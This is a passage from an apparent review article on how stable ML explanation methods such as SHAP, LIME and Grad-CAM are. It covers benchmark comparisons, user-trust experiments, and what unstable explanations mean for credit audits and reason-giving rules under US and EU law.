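Only the ImageNet results come from networks performing the task they were trained for. On CIFAR-10, the networks sorted pictures enlarged from 32 pixels wide into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's last layer with one for 80 categories, but say that they did no fine-tuning on the dataset. Unless they trained the new layer separately, the maps explained arbitrary predictions. Grad-CAM's lead is probably large enough to hold despite these problems, but the order of the other three methods is less certain.

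### Does the network matter as much as the method?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the explanation method and less on the network. The combined scores of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differed by about 0.2, while the largest difference between networks for a single method was 0.09.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that neither a network nor a method is stable by itself. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning. To avoid counting corrected mistakes as instability, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

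The comparison used two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, calculated with a more elaborate formula than Grad-CAM's. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index of the areas highlighted at the two stages, and correlation is calculated over the full saliency maps.

| Network | LayerCAM: overlap | Grad-CAM++: overlap | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
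|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability was measured by overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so only the top two swapped places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. They pay less attention to the correlations, by which ResNet50V2 ranked first with both methods. The order of the networks therefore depended more on the stability measure than on the saliency method.

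The study measures how explanations change during training, not how they respond to a changed input. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what a network uses, so a different map may be correct. According to Klein and colleagues, both methods also belong to the group whose ranks vary most between networks. This makes the result less surprising and harder to extend to LIME or SHAP. Elangovan and Ting say that perturbation-based methods have yet to be tested.

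Tests of input changes give their claim some support. Repetto and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ was much less stable on ConvNeXt than on the other convolutional networks when they tested it on low-contrast skin images. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who used photographs, found that Grad-CAM got its highest ImageNet stability score on ConvNeXt. The two studies used different methods, images and input changes, but a stability score from one network still can't be assumed to hold for another. Elangovan and Ting recommend testing at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, or limiting any claim to the method tested.

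### Text

LIME has done much better on text. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) generated explanations for two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One was BERT, an early transformer, and the other was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. For each model and dataset, they used 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words.

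Adding noise can't slightly alter a word, so the researchers replaced words with others of related meaning, such as "poet" for "writer". They searched for replacements that changed the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. The table gives the rank correlation between the explanations before and after one replacement. SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB of longer reviews.

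| Method | Family | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Perturbation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | Perturbation | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

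Leave-one-out applies occlusion to text by removing one word at a time. Yang and colleagues call one method the plain gradient, but they multiply the gradient by the numbers that represent each word.

They conclude that perturbation-based methods are more stable, the opposite of the 2018 claim. Their ranking doesn't quite support this, since Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, beat leave-one-out, a perturbation-based one, in all four columns. The margins are much smaller on the BiLSTM than on BERT.

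The test suits LIME for two reasons. First, replacing a word is a large change, and the measure doesn't divide by the size of that change, so small sampling errors have little effect on the result. Second, a review has far fewer words than a photograph has pixels, which makes LIME's linear model easier to fit. Both reasons fit the theory, in which sampling error hurts perturbation-based methods most when there are many features.

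The ranking of the five methods was unchanged in two checks. In the first, using BERT on SST-2, Yang and colleagues replaced words in random order rather than in order of their influence on the prediction. LIME's correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and leave-one-out's from 0.64 to 0.76, which halved the gap between them. In the second, the replacement words came from a different dictionary.

Some of the changed explanations may be justified, though. In one example, the search replaced "movie" with "special", which is not a synonym. Four postgraduates rated the similarity in meaning at about 2.7 to 2.8 out of 3 after one replacement, but between 2.1 and 2.4 after three. The filter checked only the label, so the model's confidence could still have changed.

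More recent text studies are less useful for comparing the stability of the two families. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with KernelSHAP and with attention rollout, which traces the attention weights inside a transformer, but it uses SHAP mainly for qualitative analysis because of practical difficulties. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses 1,000 variants for LIME, 500 model runs for SHAP and 100 steps for Integrated Gradients to balance stability against computing time. Because these numbers differ so much, a difference in stability could come from the number of samples as easily as from the type of method.

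### Differences within and between the families

In the four studies with figures for both families, the methods within the gradient family differ from one another more than the family averages do:

- **Photographs (Klein and colleagues):** the family averages are 4.4 ranks apart, while the gradient-based methods span 8.1 ranks.
- **ImageNet (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar):** LIME's combined score is 0.20 below the average of the gradient-based methods, which span 0.29.
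- **BERT on SST-2 (Yang and colleagues):** the averages differ by 0.14 and the gradient-based methods span 0.23.
- **Neural networks in OpenXAI:** the average logarithms differ by 6.2 and the gradient-based methods span 14.0.

These comparisons are only descriptive, because a family with more methods tends to span a wider range. The OpenXAI result also depends entirely on SmoothGrad. Without it, the gradient-based methods range from 2.4 to 4.0, well below SHAP at 11.4 and LIME at 14.3.

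The table lists the best and worst methods from the two families in each study. It leaves out attention-based methods, which ranked first on scans and point clouds.

| Study | Data type | Most stable | Least stable | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, *Rethinking Stability* | Tabular | SmoothGrad | Shown only in plots | Percentage change in each score, relative to internal values or outputs |
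| Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenXAI* | Tabular | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad on five of eight datasets | Change in the whole explanation, relative to internal values |
| Klein and colleagues | Images | Expected Gradients | LIME and KernelSHAP | Average rank on six metrics |
| Klein and colleagues | Medical scans | Expected Gradients | KernelSHAP | Average rank on six metrics |
| Klein and colleagues | Point clouds | Layer-wise relevance propagation | LIME | Average rank on six metrics |
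| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Photographs | Grad-CAM | LIME | Average of structural similarity, rank agreement and top-100 overlap |
| Yang and colleagues | Film reviews | LIME | Gradient times input | Rank agreement and top-five overlap after word replacements |

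## How does instability affect users' trust?

Most people who rely on explanations never see a stability score. A loan officer or a doctor sees one list of feature scores or one saliency map, usually once, and decides what to do with it. Only a few experiments have directly tested whether instability changes that decision.

Researchers use "trust" to mean several things. Reported trust is what people say in a questionnaire, such as how strongly they agree that a system is trustworthy. Reliance, which *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) calls "demonstrated trust", is what people do, such as adopting the model's recommendation. Warranted trust is reliance that matches how reliable the model or explanation is. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of mismatch: overtrust, when a user follows a wrong suggestion,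 and undertrust, when a user rejects a right one.

The trust people report often doesn't match how they act. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues adjusted the probabilities that a model displayed to allow for how people weigh risks. Participants' decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely, but their answers to "Do you trust the model more?" didn't change. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), users who reported more trust were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice, so the two effects cancelled out.

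Warranted trust is harder to measure. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) consider it practically impossible to check whether trust exactly matches trustworthiness, so they test whether people trust better models more.

The effect of instability also depends on whether users are trusting the prediction or the explanation. For the German Credit applicant whom the model rated 94% likely to be a bad risk, two runs of SHAP gave entirely different main reasons. That disagreement doesn't make the prediction less reliable. Even if a loan officer is right to rely on the 94%, they could be wrong to tell the applicant that savings were the main problem.

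### Why instability should matter

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it would probably have been different had the model worked differently. If another run might just as easily have named a different feature, the feature shown to the user is hardly evidence.

In the earlier example of two features with true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, 76% of runs put them in the right order. Someone with no prior opinion about which feature matters more should therefore be 76% sure after one run. If the true scores are equal, the order reveals nothing. An unstable explanation thus usually gives some ground for relying on it, but less than it appears to. (The 76% also assumes that the method would be right with unlimited samples, which no rerun can confirm.)

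A user who sees an explanation only once can't tell that it is unstable, because they have nothing to compare it with. In this example, a second run would reveal a different order only 36% of the time, and five runs would reveal one about 75% of the time.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that people often overlook how much LIME's rankings vary, and warns that high uncertainty about whether explanations are valid can erode trust. But this can happen only if users learn of the uncertainty, and some loss of trust may be appropriate. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), many studies assume that explanations should increase trust, although explanations can also help people recognise a prediction they shouldn't trust. A study that counts any fall in trust as a failure would therefore misjudge users who react sensibly to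 an unstable explanation.

### Explanations edited to be stable or unstable

In the most direct experiment, reported in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues recruited only 30 people through their own social networks at the University of Technology Sydney. Participants predicted secondary-school students' grades from ten facts, such as study time and absences, using a model's prediction for one student and a LIME chart. The researchers then made two small changes to the student's record, one after the other, and updated the chart each time.

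The chart's weights changed slightly in the stable version and a lot in the unstable version. The researchers made these changes by hand, so the experiment measures how people respond to instability, not how much instability LIME produces.

Reported trust, measured by five statements rated from 1 to 5, did not differ significantly between the two versions, but the behavioural measure was higher for the stable version ($t = 3.842$, $p < 0.001$). If the test used one pair of scores per participant, the average difference was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, which is fairly large.

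Wang and colleagues conclude that stability increases trust, but their behavioural measure is the share of "appropriate decisions". By that measure, a participant who distrusted an unstable chart and worked out the right grade alone would count as trusting it, and one who followed a misleading chart to a wrong grade would count as distrusting it. The measure may therefore capture how well people did the task rather than trust, and a stable chart would naturally help with the task. Each participant also did only two tasks per version.

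The questionnaire result is also weak evidence. In another part of the study, answers to the same questions did not differ significantly with and without an explanation, so the questions were unlikely to reveal an effect of changing the explanation's stability. With 30 participants, the test would also often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

That other part of the study compared accurate explanations, inaccurate explanations and no explanation, using LIME-style and SHAP-style charts. The researchers ranked the features by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does when someone shuffles one column of the data. They then edited the charts to match that ranking or to differ from it substantially. Participants made more appropriate decisions with either kind of chart than with none, but their decisions did not differ significantly between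 accurate and inaccurate charts, even though they could consult the true ranking.

If inaccuracy alone didn't affect decisions, it can't easily explain the difference between stable and unstable charts. The unstable charts were probably also less accurate, since their weights changed a lot while the model stayed the same.

### When an update changes the reasons

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran three larger experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 30 cases. In each case, they made a first decision, saw the model's prediction and the two features that SHAP scored as supporting it most, and then decided again.

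After 15 cases, Wang and Yin announced a model update and gave each participant one of three retrained models. All three made the same predictions on the remaining cases. The top two features were the same as the old model's in one, about half the same in another, and almost entirely different in the third. Any difference in trust between the groups should therefore come from the explanations. Participants never learned whether their decisions or the model's were correct.

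In the first experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a topic few people know much about. The other two experiments were about loan defaults. In a pilot survey, 184 people had rated income, credit score and loan amount as relevant to default, and the applicant's state and the month of the loan as irrelevant. One loan experiment replaced irrelevant features with relevant ones, and the other did the reverse.

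The table compares participants whose top features almost all changed with those whose features stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Reported trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, new features more plausible | 394 | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
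| Loans, new features less plausible | 412 | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

Changing the explanations did not reliably affect how often participants adopted the model's prediction in any of the experiments. The uncertainty intervals for the effects on reported trust just included zero, but the effects were larger, about 0.52 in each direction, among participants who had correctly learned how the first model worked.

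A change in the model's reasons did not in itself reduce trust. People reported more trust when the new reasons looked sensible and less when they looked odd. Among those who understood the first model, people who noticed more change tended to think the updated model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements.

Many participants barely noticed the change. In the mushroom experiment, people who saw almost all the top features change rated the change only 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who saw them stay the same, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Only 98 of the 361 participants correctly answered all three questions about how the first model worked, although Wang and Yin had chosen cases that repeated three simple patterns.

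Wang and Yin regard the effects they measured as probable upper limits because the changes were so pronounced. That is reasonable for announced updates, but it may not hold for reruns. Their participants could attribute the change to the update, whereas a loan officer who gets two different reasons for the same refusal on the same day has no such explanation and might react more strongly.

### When methods disagree

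Data scientists often see conflicting explanations because they run several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees judged disagreement mainly by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of scores from different methods couldn't be compared directly.

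Methods can disagree without being unstable. In the example of the lender with two limits, the plain gradient and the Shapley values differ, but each would be the same on every rerun. As with an unstable method, the user still has to choose which explanation to believe.

One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other, and the interviewee would trust the prediction only if given the first explanation. Trust in the model would then depend on which method someone happened to run, or on the random seed if a single method gave bankruptcy different signs on different runs.

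In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS to 25 researchers and practitioners, and asked which explanation they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, and gradient times input in 7.0% of its own.

They gave three main kinds of reason:

- In 33% of responses, the reason was that one method was inherently better, because of its theory or because it was newer, for example. One participant wrote that "gradient explanations are more unstable", the opposite of the 2018 claim.
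- In 32%, one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better.
- In 23%, the participant considered LIME and SHAP the right methods for tabular data.

A better reason to choose KernelSHAP here was that, with only seven features, the researchers could include all 128 coalitions and avoid the error that comes from sampling them. With many more features, a preference for KernelSHAP would not prevent that error.

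Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two would use a measure such as faithfulness. Choosing whichever explanation matches intuition is especially risky, because someone who tries enough methods or seeds will probably find one that confirms what they already believe.

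### How closely do people read explanations?

Users can notice instability only if they pay some attention to the scores. Spillner and colleagues found that many people did not read explanations carefully, contrary to what the researchers had assumed. They analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants decided alone, then decided again after seeing an AI suggestion. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature scores as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

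In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this second step. This figure may include people who saw no explanation, which would exaggerate the inattention. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this instruction.

The hidden check was a harsh test because it was hidden too well, as Spillner and colleagues concede, and because it came in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. The quicker participants' final decisions were at least as accurate as those of people who took longer, so they were not being careless. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after participants saw the AI's suggestions, but the AI alone was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

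When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations were particularly persuasive for people without AI experience, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text increased their trust in the AI but didn't help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Someone who glances at a chart for a few seconds probably takes in only the first feature or two. They would miss changes further down, even if they saw both versions.

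Explanations that are easy to understand can also lead people to unjustified conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people what they could and couldn't infer from four kinds of explanation. Lists of feature importance were among the easiest to understand, but also among the most likely to lead people to infer things that the lists did not contain. People who made this mistake tended to be overconfident. The researchers used accurate explanations of simple models and didn't ask about stability. But a list of scores doesn't show whether another run would produce the same list, so readers could easily assume that it would.

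### Showing the uncertainty

One remedy is to show a margin of error next to each score. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested this in *Show or Suppress?* with a system that rated wine from chemical measurements, two of which, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain. They calculated how much this uncertainty could change each feature's score and displayed the result as a plus-or-minus figure. This is closer to input stability than to rerun stability, because the variation comes from the measurements and not from the explanation method's random draws.

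The analysis covered 131 participants, each of whom used two versions of the system on 15 wines apiece. Showing the margins increased the average decision time from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds but did not significantly change trust, confidence or the number of correct decisions compared with an ordinary explanation.

When the margins were visible, participants who were less comfortable with uncertainty gave ratings 3.58 points away from the system's on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.11 points for the others. The system's accept-or-reject prediction was correct for every wine, so departing from it never helped, and the study can't show whether the margins would help people reject a bad prediction.

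Interviews with 12 other people showed how differently users can read the same figures. One trusted the system less after seeing the margins. Another disagreed with a score of −0.1 for vinegar taint and saw that its margin was 1.0. The margin was correct, but she used it to justify using a positive score that fitted her original belief.

Wang, Zhang and Lim also tried giving uncertain features less weight in the explanation and shifting some of their scores to other features. Average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". One interviewee no longer felt the need to consider the measurement uncertainty, assuming the system had already accounted for it. Ignoring the uncertainty would be reasonable if the adjustment were correct, but the higher trust rating doesn't show that the adjustment was correct.

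More recent experiments are encouraging but do not test the effect of instability. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different result. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. Ranges no longer increased reliance when the researchers hid key features. The ranges describe which inputs would change the result, not how much an explanation varies.

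*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested five medical experts on images of blood cells. Even when shown the model's uncertainty, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In two of three types of case, adding an explanation of where the uncertainty came from raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones. Results for the third type were mixed. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the uncertainty they saw was in the model's predictions. None of these experiments showed users how much SHAP or LIME scores vary between runs.

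### Too much trust and too little

Instability that users can't see encourages them to trust explanations more than they should. A bank employee who runs SHAP once per applicant can't see that a different feature might rank first in another run, as often happened on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Each explanation looks as definite as a stable one. The employee might then advise an applicant to work on the wrong thing, even if the prediction was sound.

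Visible instability can cause the opposite error. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, a study of AI chatbots, found that inconsistent responses threatened users' trust more than their immediate performance, and warns that people may abandon effective tools because they don't trust them. Chatbot answers are very different from feature scores, but a loan officer who sees SHAP's explanations change could similarly lose faith in an accurate credit model.

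Conflict can also be useful when someone presents it deliberately. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, propose showing users a conflicting prediction, with its own explanation, to discourage them from relying too heavily on the first. The conflict gives users a reason to reconsider the decision, which two runs of SHAP on the same prediction would not do, because both explain the same answer.

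How users should respond to instability depends on which part of the explanation changes. On the German Credit dataset, rerunning SHAP changed the third-ranked feature far more often than the first. A user who dismissed the whole explanation because the third feature kept changing would also dismiss the top feature, which nearly always stayed the same.

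## What does instability do to audits and legal explanations?

A refused loan applicant may act on the reasons the bank gives, and an auditor may later have to check them. Both are harder to do if another run of the same method would have given different reasons.

### One refusal, two sets of reasons

Two runs of SHAP on the same model and prediction had no main reason in common for the German Credit applicant whom Hwang and colleagues call Alice. The table shows what she might do with each set of reasons.

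| | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Credit amount, existing credit lines, loan duration | Savings, checking account, credit history |
| Obvious advice | Ask for a smaller, shorter loan and close a credit line | Save more, keep a higher balance and repay on time |
| Time needed | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Mistakes she might look for | A credit line she has already closed | A wrong balance, or someone else's late payment |

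If the bank sends Alice the original reasons, she may reapply next week for a smaller loan and be refused again. With the other reasons, she might save for a year when a smaller loan would have been enough. SHAP scores don't show which changes would lead to approval, because they only divide up one prediction. The bank could check whether a smaller loan would be approved by running the model on her data with the lower amount, which involves no random draws.

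An appeal has a similar problem. Suppose the bank has recorded her savings as zero by mistake. The original reasons don't mention savings, so she has no cause to check that entry. If she appeals on other grounds and the bank reruns SHAP to prepare its reply, the reply may give savings, checking account and credit history as the reasons. The bank would then seem to have changed its story, although the decision and the model stayed the same.

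An auditor who reruns the method and gets different reasons has to work out why. The bank might have used another version of the model or made the reasons up, or the random draws might have differed. A quick check is to add the SHAP scores to the average output over the background data. The total must equal the model's output, so a different total means that the model or the input has changed. Hwang and colleagues found that, for one neural network on Give Me Some Credit, the totals from two of their own separately produced sets of explanations differed by up to 0.216 on a probability scale. A matching total is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, since two different models can give one applicant the same output.

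If the totals match, the auditor still needs to know whether the method ordinarily produces the bank's list. A few reruns aren't enough to tell. If the list appears in 5% of runs, 20 reruns will all miss it with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and it takes 59 reruns to bring that below 5%. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, 59 reruns would take about nine minutes for one applicant and 59 days for all 9,000.

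### What the auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, internal values and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

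An auditor with black-box access can use occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, but can't compute exact gradients. The auditor can approximate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and watching the output, but this fails if the system rounds its answers. In the linear credit model, an extra $100 of income raises the output by 0.001, which disappears if the bank's system reports two decimal places. Outside audits may therefore have to rely on LIME and KernelSHAP, whose results can vary between runs.

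Query limits increase the variation. With ten features and 100 background records, KernelSHAP needs about 100,000 model outputs to cover every coalition for one applicant. An auditor limited to a few thousand queries has to sample, which makes the scores noisier. An auditor without the bank's background data also has to use a substitute, which may make the scores differ from the bank's even without sampling noise.

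Casper and colleagues argue that explanations based only on changing inputs are frequently misleading, and that white-box access helps by adding gradient-based methods. These methods offer a limited gain in stability, because the plain gradient can still differ sharply between similar applicants and is useless for the tree-based models common in credit scoring. For those models, white-box access mainly helps by letting the auditor use TreeSHAP and avoid coalition sampling. To reproduce a bank's record, an auditor probably needs outside-the-box access most, because the seed, the settings and the background records are not part of the model.

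*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. This is a good argument for audits of decisions, since the auditor observes a refusal directly, but it doesn't apply to SHAP scores, which are estimated from many queries.

Banks may object that fuller access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own calculations through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Either arrangement would let auditors rerun Alice's explanation with the original seed and background. Casper and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider can produce explanations that make harmful decisions look harmless, so an audit should not rely on explanations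 alone.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to tell a consumer about a refusal. It must either state the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Applicants then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that runs SHAP only on request might therefore run it almost three months after the notice, when its software or background sample may have changed.

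The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details that matter here:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
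- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. Running SHAP on the scoring model would miss it if the refusal came from a separate rule.

The applicant therefore needs to see only which features made the list, not the sizes or signs of their scores. Top-k overlap, with $k$ no higher than four, is thus the most relevant measure of stability for these notices. Alice's two lists have an overlap of zero. Either might pass if the rule only required factors that the model considered, because the model presumably used all six. But the lender must disclose every principal reason, and two lists that share nothing can't both be complete. Sending her all six would exceed the number described as helpful in the commentary.

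The commentary lets lenders choose how to select reasons and describes two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. For a linear model, the methods amount to SHAP scores with two different backgrounds, and they can produce different main reasons. Suppose the linear credit model, which adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of income, also subtracts 0.02 for each $1,000 of debt. The applicant earns $28,000 and owes $10,000.

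| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Income score | Debt score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $45,000 | $4,000 | −0.17 | −0.12 | Income |
| Applicants who only just passed | $36,000 | $4,000 | −0.08 | −0.12 | Debt |

Regulation B thus allows the main reason to depend on the comparison group. But once the lender has calculated the averages, each of the two approved methods gives the same answer every time. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. A method whose reruns disagree completely would have difficulty meeting this standard. If two runs each give three reasons and share none, at least one run can match no more than one of the three reasons given by an approved method. That run could still match the other approved method's list, and the commentary doesn't define "substantially similar".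 A neural network also has no separate score for each factor, so it isn't clear how to compare its results with those of the approved methods.

The CFPB once told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), not to use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A note added that post-hoc explanations, which are calculated after the decision, only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. Rerunning the explanation would be an obvious part of that check. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons weren't the real ones.

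The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the regulator's statements about algorithms, but the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons. The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* lists three major changes, which concern disparate impact (rules that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group), discouraging applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. The current commentary on reasons still contains the requirements described above.

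The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* also generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. It doesn't mention the explanation method, its seed or its background data. A lender with a computerised system may discard its copy of the notice if it can regenerate the information in time for an examination. With unseeded SHAP, the regenerated notice might give different reasons, so the lender should keep the original.

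### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote that the EU Court of Justice would have to settle how much explanation this requires. The Court largely did so on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

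The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

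The ruling does not require explanations to be stable, but it suggests that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A bank can work this out by changing Alice's data and running the model again, and it will get the same answer every time. The answer still isn't unique. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 sets of changes that would reverse the decision for each person in the German Credit data. A list of SHAP scores fits the ruling less well, because it estimates how much each feature contributed and doesn't describe the procedure. People can request an explanation at any time, including after the decision. If Alice asked twice and got two unrelated lists, the bank would find it hard to call either one meaningful.

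Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers people who are significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They have the right to ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Like the GDPR, Article 86 sets no stability test for explanations.

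It is less clear when the Article 86 right starts to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists systems for access to essential services, the category that contains credit scoring, among those postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from the Act's original general date of 2 August 2026, so the postponement doesn't appear to cover it. On a literal reading, the right already applies, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. Applicants can be confident of the right only from 2 December 2027, though a cautious bank would prepare to answer requests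 now.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Alice and the bank want different things from an explanation. She may want to challenge the refusal, and the bank would prefer reasons that she can't challenge. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context, in contrast to a cooperative one such as a developer looking for errors in a model. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial contexts because the provider has too much freedom to shape them. The provider chooses four things:

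- **The method.** Bordt and colleagues explained one person's income prediction with two versions of SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse a prediction. SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while DiCE gave its largest to the ninth.
- **The settings.** These include LIME's kernel width and number of samples.
- **The model.** A linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset. SHAP could still explain them differently for a person who got the same prediction from both.
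- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, SHAP compared one person either with their own group or with everyone. The switch moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

These are mostly single examples, so they show what a provider could do but not how often the choice would matter. None of the four choices depends on random draws, so a bank that used the same seed for every applicant would still have them all. A bank that varied the seed would have a fifth, because it could run SHAP several times and send the most convenient list. If a list appears in 5% of runs, the bank would need an average of 20 runs to get it, which would take about three minutes at the speed mentioned earlier.

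Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should test its decisions directly and ignore the bank's explanations. To look for discrimination, for instance, the examiner could choose a dataset and compare approval rates between groups in it. This is sound advice for an auditor, but it doesn't help Alice, who can't query the model and is legally entitled to reasons.

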